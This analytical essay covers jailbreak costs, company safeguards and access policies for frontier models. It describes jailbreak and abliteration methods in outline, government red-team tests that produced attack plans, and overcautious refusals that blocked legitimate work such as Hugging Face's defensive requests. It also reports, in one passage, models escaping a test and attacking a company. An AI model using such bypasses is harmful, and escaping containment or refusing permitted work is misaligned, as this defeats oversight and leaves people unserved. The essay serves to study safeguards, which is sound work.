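cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, then runs about a hundred tests on only the combinations that do well. The calculation also discounts near-duplicates. The table shows the results. It also shows the share of technical requests, asked without a jailbreak, that each company's system blocked before the model answered.

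| Topic | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 3% | $307 |
| Biological | 81% | over $14,200 | 97% | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 3% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

The ranking of topics depends on the method. Cyber was the cheapest topic to break on Grok in the announcement, at $24, but the most expensive of the four broken in this table. The companies ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

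The $14,200 comes from a statistical rule for searches that find nothing. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would, so an attacker would have to try more than 300 on average. They converted that minimum number of attempts into dollars. Every model and topic for which the search found nothing got the same figure, so it doesn't show that Claude's biology safeguards are any stronger than Grok's.

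The cost also includes the price of using the model, so a company could double its figure by doubling its prices, without improving its safeguards.

### Better protection in biology

The blocking rates suggest that biology held up because Google and SpaceXAI put a filter in front of their models for biology and little or nothing for explosives or cyberattacks. SpaceXAI's recent work followed the same pattern. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5, but the numbers for the other four topics were similar or higher for Grok 4.5.

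Other safeguards can protect a topic without a filter of this kind. OpenAI's system blocked only 3% of the technical chemistry requests before GPT-5.6 Sol could answer, yet no chemistry jailbreak was universal. The model's own refusals, or checks on its answers, must have stopped the rest. A filter that catches plain requests may do little against disguised ones, since Grok blocked 39% of the chemistry requests and chemistry was still its cheapest topic to jailbreak in the table.

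The UK AI Security Institute had seen the same unevenness in models released up to October 2025. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some very recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute found such a difference between two frontier models on the same topic, biological misuse, and found that a single model could take much longer to break on that topic than on others.

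Companies spend different amounts on safeguards and choose which of their models get the best ones. Biology gets more protection partly because companies can block a topic with few harmless uses more broadly without annoying many customers, whereas a broad block on cybersecurity would stop programmers from doing their jobs.

The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Cisco tried to extract information about biological weapons from 15 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco's success rates also varied widely, from 8% to 88%. The researchers gradually steered each conversation towards the subject and got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

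At an 8% success rate, an attacker needs about 12 attempts on average, and at 88% usually one. Cisco's results may look much worse than FAR.AI's for biology because a single useful answer is far easier to get than a technique that works on 54 requests out of 72. A conversation that adapts to each reply is also a stronger attack than a prepared script.

### What FAR.AI did not test

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that change after each failure, which are often the most effective against well-defended models. One such attack, once developed, broke Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330. The UK AI Security Institute's experts also broke GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. The $14,000 is therefore a minimum for one fairly simple search method.

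On a sample that people also checked, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If that miss rate held for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the threshold. In biology, the graders missed 20 of 60 successes, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%.

The effect on strong jailbreaks must be smaller than that, because hundreds of them passed, including the ten against Grok 4.3 in biology. But the zeros in biology are less reassuring than they look. The researchers have better evidence for Claude and GPT, because people checked 200 answers from the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks.

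The ranking also doesn't measure how often safeguards block ordinary users' harmless requests, because the test contained none. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 requests before Fable 5 could answer, but in July 2026 it was also blocking many harmless biology requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that covers both harmful and harmless requests but gives more weight to refusing the harmful ones.

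Any ranking also goes out of date quickly, since a company can change its safeguards without changing the model's name. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a month of regularly asking models from ten developers the same biology questions. Most changed little, but in early November one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to answering 57%.

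Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for newer models, though it measures the chance that a single attempt works.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

If attempts were independent, ten attempts on chemical weapons would have a 44% chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 13% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's newer model still appears less protected than OpenAI's, but by a factor of two to four. The two tests are too different to show whether Google has caught up since July.

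Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per attempt was 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. An attacker therefore gains a good deal by choosing which model to target, even among models released around the same time.

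### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used its collection of attacks to propose a rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A frontier model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of these attacks reliably gets practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI argues that any developer could comply by using defences that competitors already use in their products and have described publicly. These include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering both requests and answers, and testing combinations of jailbreaks.

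*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them between models. The standard would provide one, and governments could require it in their contracts or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

Its weakness is that developers could train their models to resist the listed techniques while leaving them vulnerable to others. FAR.AI accepts this and plans to revise the list. It treats a failure as proof of poor security but doesn't treat a pass as a guarantee of good security. That seems right, since earlier defences that did very well on fixed tests usually failed against attackers who adapted.

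Companies with weaker safeguards may also take a while to catch up. Timm and colleagues think the best safeguards took more than a year of repeated improvement. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes Gleave as fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently, but two companies have now withstood his team's attacks. FAR.AI gave frontier developers an uncensored version before publication so that they could correct errors and work on the weaknesses.

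### The government's own attempt

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested four chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains that GAO chose the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

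According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced a plan that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. The plans included specific targets and methods. The safeguards reacted every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators always got around them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

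ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran the test once on each platform and did not disclose which one produced which plan. The results therefore can't be used to rank the companies. All four attempts succeeded, but four is a small sample. Even if each attempt had only a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed about one time in 20.

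GAO's results can be reconciled with FAR.AI's finding that two of the four companies' safeguards were hard to break. GAO needed only one plan per platform, rather than a technique that worked on most requests in a topic, and its investigators could change tactics as they went along. They also finished before Fable 5 came out in June. Someone planning a single attack is in much the same position as GAO, so GAO's test is probably more realistic for that threat.

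GAO found that the information in the plans wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours, which GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months. This may matter most for people who lack the patience or skill to do the research themselves. Properly measuring how much the chatbots helped would require a second group doing the same task without one. The UK AI Security Institute ran such a comparison for a laboratory task, writing instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for those with only the internet.

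All four companies told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection, and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring. GAO's Kevin Walsh acknowledged the companies' efforts but concluded that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous". Repeating the tests on the current models would show how much the improvements helped.

### Models that nobody can patch

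FAR.AI ranked only models that run on their developers' servers, which leaves out open-weight models, the easiest to misuse. These run on the user's own computer, where no staff review conversations or ban accounts. If the user doesn't install the developer's classifiers, the only protection is the model's own refusals.

Even for a hosted model, those refusals can be unreliable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests in one biology test when OpenAI switched its classifiers off. With the full safeguards on, it refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. If OpenAI had published the early version for download, it could not have replaced the copies people already had.

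Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals altogether. They can train it further on examples in which it complies, or suppress the activations associated with refusing, which produces an "abliterated" model. The US House Committee on Homeland Security let lawmakers try such models at a closed demonstration, according to AI Law Wiki.

FAR.AI took a similar shortcut, using a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write its test requests and the sample answers it based its grading criteria on. It also used open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused.

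In the earlier formula, a developer's patches hold the number of working jailbreaks at r × T. For a downloaded model, T has no limit. If people find r jailbreaks a month and nobody can patch them, the number after t months is simply

N = r × t

Someone who has removed the model's refusals doesn't need a jailbreak, so it hardly matters that 20 discoveries a month would leave 240 working jailbreaks after a year. A developer can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one and share copies of it.

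The main protection is therefore that the model can't do much harm. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody could make it. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats, and trained it on hacking exercises. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

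This test is more informative than checking whether the model refuses, because it assumes the safeguards will fail. But a determined group might later find a better training method, and the developer can't withdraw the model then. As open-weight models improve, more of them will be suitable for serious attacks, even if they remain some months behind the best closed models.

Government testing may miss open-weight models. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, citing Reuters, reports that US officials told companies a planned voluntary pre-release testing programme would not include them. Yet testing before release is most valuable for these models because nobody can repair them afterwards.

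### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Developers could also remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't erase it, so removing the refusals makes that knowledge available again. If a model never learned how to make a certain weapon, removing its refusals won't reveal how.

The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful sources during training can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones. The institute says it remains unclear how precise and effective the technique can be in practice.

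Choosing which documents to remove is difficult because the same paper on a virus can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. If developers remove only the most dangerous documents, the model may work out some of the missing steps from ordinary biology, but removing much more makes it less useful to doctors and researchers. The method also seems better suited to biology than to cybersecurity, where the dangerous skill is largely the ability to understand and write programs, which developers want their models to have.

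An attacker can also give the model the missing knowledge by training it on the relevant documents, or by including them in a request and asking for an explanation. This is harder than removing refusals, because the attacker has to find the right material and recognise it. Novices, who would benefit most from a chatbot's help, are the least able to identify that material.

Developers have to filter the data before training, so the method can't fix a model that people have already downloaded. It also protects the public only to the extent that other developers filter their data too, because an attacker can instead download any equally capable model released without filtering.

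## Can developers limit access until the safeguards are ready?

A developer that doubts its safeguards can delay a model's release or limit it to fewer people. In the formula N = A × p × T, restricting access lowers A, the number of attempts, while faster patching lowers T. Many companies now use tiered access, in which verified users get capabilities that the general public does not.

### Selected partners

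Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but didn't offer it to the public. About 50 organisations used it through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers who cared less about safety, and that defenders should use them first.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws in about two months. On 2 June, the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

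If each of the 200 organisations let 100 employees use the model, 20,000 people would have access, or one for every 60,000 weekly users of ChatGPT. These employees would also have little reason to look for jailbreaks, since partners get a version with fewer safeguards. But limiting access leaves defenders outside the group without the model. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times the number it had admitted to the group.

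In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It released Fable 5 to the public one week later. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic settled for strong safeguards with a wide safety margin, although it had said they needed to be both strong and precise.

### Verified users

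OpenAI gives some users access to abilities that it withholds from others. When it described its Astra model in September 2026, it said only a small group of "alpha testers" would get the full cybersecurity abilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). The group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI wouldn't name the companies. It planned to admit more defenders once it was confident that the model helped them without helping attackers too much.

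The public version refuses more requests. In one cybersecurity test, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra might also refuse legitimate requests.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams and life scientists can apply to separate verification programmes. Approved users normally have to let the company keep their data for 30 days, which may be unacceptable to a hospital or a bank. Anthropic plans to offer a version in which the automatic monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems.

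Verification may leave fewer skilled people with a reason to break the public model's safeguards, though it barely changes how many people can try. A penetration tester whose ordinary work a chatbot refuses has both the skill and a reason to break its safeguards, much like the students who attacked Sky TV's encryption. An approved account that allows the work removes that reason. The benefit depends on how quickly the company handles applications, and independent researchers may find it hard to prove that they qualify.

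### Weaker models for risky requests

Anthropic also limits access request by request. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, Anthropic sends it to a different model, Claude Opus 5 for biology and chemistry questions and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. Every user can still probe the classifiers, and anyone who gets past them reaches Fable, the stronger model. Because users are notified when the model changes, an attacker also learns which wording failed.

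Legitimate users can find it hard to predict when the system will switch models. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can trigger a switch. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators for *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The system sometimes switched to Opus 4.8 halfway through. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity. These refusals also made it harder for outsiders to measure what the model could do. Anthropic has since narrowed its blocks.

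### Identity checks and bans

Boko Haram's units simply switched accounts when a company banned one, so bans work better when a new account is expensive.

In the earlier example of an automated search, the attacker needed 5,000 accounts. At an invented price of $1 each, the accounts would cost $5,000. If each required a verified identity, at an invented price of $50, they would cost $250,000. Either total is far more than the $330 that an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost when the testers were exempt from bans. But someone who finds a jailbreak by hand with a single account would pay only $50 for the verified identity.

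Identity checks also affect everyone else. A user may not want a chatbot company to hold a copy of their passport together with a record of their questions, and some people have no suitable documents. A company can affect fewer people by asking for identification only when someone wants to use a restricted ability, which is roughly how the cybersecurity programmes work.

### The November pause

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. In it, he calls a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down enough to manage the risks. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. It would also limit how quickly companies could use new models to build their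 successors and slow the release of more capable models in general.

Amodei lists steps that Anthropic has already taken voluntarily, including pausing the general release of new frontier models. He explains, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has already delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve. It applies only to new models, so the public kept access to Fable 5.2.

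In a separate decision, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. No incident prompted the delay. Some news coverage combined the two decisions and described the six weeks as a delay in release.

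The release pause is more directly relevant to jailbreaks. Anthropic decided that classifiers it had accepted for Fable 5.2 were inadequate for a more capable model. This fits the view that safeguards have to improve just to keep expected harm constant, because each successful jailbreak of a stronger model helps an attacker more.

Waiting improves a safeguard only if people use the time to test and repair it. In Anderson's idealised model, ten times as much testing before launch cuts the risk from each later attempt to a tenth, but waiting six months without further testing leaves it unchanged.

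OpenAI and Google made different choices in the same months.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI | Limits Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a few partners, after delaying the model by several weeks |
| 30 September | Google | Gives Gemini 4 Argon to approved cybersecurity partners |
| 13 October | Google | Releases Argon more widely |
| 28 October | Google | Gives Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders |
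| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations |
| 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and through its API |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announces its pause in general releases |

Google's early releases went through Fairwind, which *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes as a limited programme for governments and trusted partners. Argon was restricted for only 13 days. According to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026), Google promised to release Carbon broadly "as soon as possible" after collecting feedback and improving its guardrails.

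Partners may not be much help in testing those guardrails. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Argon's first users got a version without them. The partners' work can show Google what legitimate requests look like, which helps reduce false positives, but Google needs people to attack the version the public will get to learn how the safeguards fail.

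### The adaptation buffer

Restrictions on one model matter less once other models can do the same things. The adaptation buffer is the time society has to prepare between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes cheaply available without safeguards.

Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why limiting access works only for a time. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that wants to stop terrorists from getting AI help with a known virus therefore has to control more and more computers, and Toner argues that such controls would become invasive and ineffective.

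In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) describes the same process in economic terms. As the cost of a capability falls, more people find it worth acquiring, and the gap grows between the access they want and the access authorities will tolerate.

The most recent range from the UK AI Security Institute, in its 2025 trends report, put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April 2026, would appear between early August and early December. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The two forecasts are not directly comparable because Anthropic's was not limited to open-weight models. The gap in cybersecurity may also differ from the gap in general ability.

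Suppose Glasswing's partners knew about all 10,000 severe flaws from the start, found no others and fixed 1,500 a month. The public got Fable 5 about two months after the partners got Mythos Preview, so only the partners had access during the first part of the buffer, and the public had a guarded model during the rest.

| Open-weight models trail by | Partners only | Guarded public access before an open equivalent | Flaws still unfixed when it appears |
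|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 2 months | 4,000 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 1,000 |
| 8 months | 2 months | 6 months | 0 |

The repair rate is invented, but it shows why a few months can matter. If partners fixed 2,500 flaws a month, they would finish in four months even with the shortest buffer. Anthropic says models now find flaws so quickly that the bottleneck is checking, reporting and fixing them. Adding engineers for that work might therefore help as much as a longer delay.

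Keeping the model private for longer changes the split between the first two periods but not necessarily the total. If d is the length of the delay and g is the time until attackers can get an equivalent model without effective safeguards, then

useful delay = min(d, g)

If an open-weight equivalent appeared after eight months, delaying public access for ten months would prevent no more misuse of this capability than delaying it for eight. Safeguards on the public model have the same limit, because someone who can download an equivalent doesn't need to jailbreak the public model.

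Developers can lengthen the buffer somewhat. A stolen copy of the model would end it immediately, so Anthropic's security work also matters. Limiting public access may also slow competitors who train their own models on a frontier model's answers. Toner favours modest delays of this kind, and adds that a good forecast also lengthens the buffer because people can start preparing before the capability exists.

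Some ways to prepare don't involve AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call for similar measures. They argue that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also prevents beneficial uses. But Toner doubts that society could adapt in time if several dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

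### Who gets left out?

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help defending itself, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Verified access could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had already been approved, but few organisations know in advance that they will need it.

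Developers have responded with subsidies and services. OpenAI offered defenders $1 billion in credits, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (2026). Google is giving Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to Carbon, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help infrastructure operators (Anthropic, 2026).

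The free scans are a particularly good answer because maintainers get a list of flaws without having to be vetted as users of the model. But a scan can't help with an emergency or with research that Anthropic didn't anticipate, and maintainers still have to fix the flaws. Anthropic concedes that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

A related complaint is that private companies decide who gets protected first. *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* ("Google plays at being the State Department"), a Polish opinion column about Fairwind, argues that governments have no alternative to handing technology companies the keys to their infrastructure (Halas, 2026). A company might favour its customers or its home government, and outsiders can't check for this if it keeps the list of recipients secret, as OpenAI does.

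Amodei proposes giving government the power to block dangerous releases through a clearly defined process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this despite many problems, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. The Fable 5 suspension shows that officials can also act without explaining themselves. Neither proposal settles who should receive early access. Published criteria and a way to appeal would make that decision fairer, whoever makes it.

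### Competitors and stolen accounts

Anthropic's pause does not bind other developers. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement. If a competitor offers the same dangerous ability with weaker safeguards, g in the formula is the time until that release. That time may be much shorter than the four to eight months for open-weight models.

Amodei replies that a leading company can influence the others. He says he asked new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and those companies then became more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's lead also encourages others to race. Recruitment is a weak incentive compared with billions of dollars in sales, so a voluntary pause probably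 won't last long if competitors keep releasing stronger models. However, the commercial penalty may be smaller than companies fear, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement.

A law could remove the disadvantage within one country. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants to block the deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. Such a law would not stop foreign developers, but according to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks safe superintelligence would require years of work and that the lead is much too short for that, but a delay of a few months to improve classifiers would be far shorter.

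Tiered access also gives criminals something new to steal. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per month of losing a working login. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one theft in a month is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

With 200,000, there would be about 200 thefts a month. A thief who got into an account with few safeguards wouldn't need a jailbreak. This is a strong reason to give each organisation only the abilities it needs, and to expand slowly. A company that knows its customers can also notice unusual behaviour more easily, such as a water utility's account suddenly scanning foreign banks.

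### Fewer outside testers

Keeping a model private also means fewer honest people test it. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, access similar to that of its employees. They can examine the system much more closely than the public can, but a few teams cannot match the variety of millions of users. Outsiders found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's two-stage classifiers that its paid testers had missed.

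A developer could test a new classifier without exposing the dangerous model by putting the classifier in front of an older model and inviting the public to attack it. Any jailbreak would reveal a weakness in the classifier but give the finder access only to the older model's abilities. Anthropic's week-long public challenge in 2025 worked much like this, since it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was far less capable than today's models.

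The test would miss some attacks. A stronger model may decode requests that the older one can't, so a disguised request that fails in the trial could succeed after the real launch. The Anthropic classifiers that use the least compute also take the model's activations as input, and engineers have to retrain that part for each new model. The developer would still need a limited trial of the complete system, with its public safeguards switched on, before opening it to everyone.
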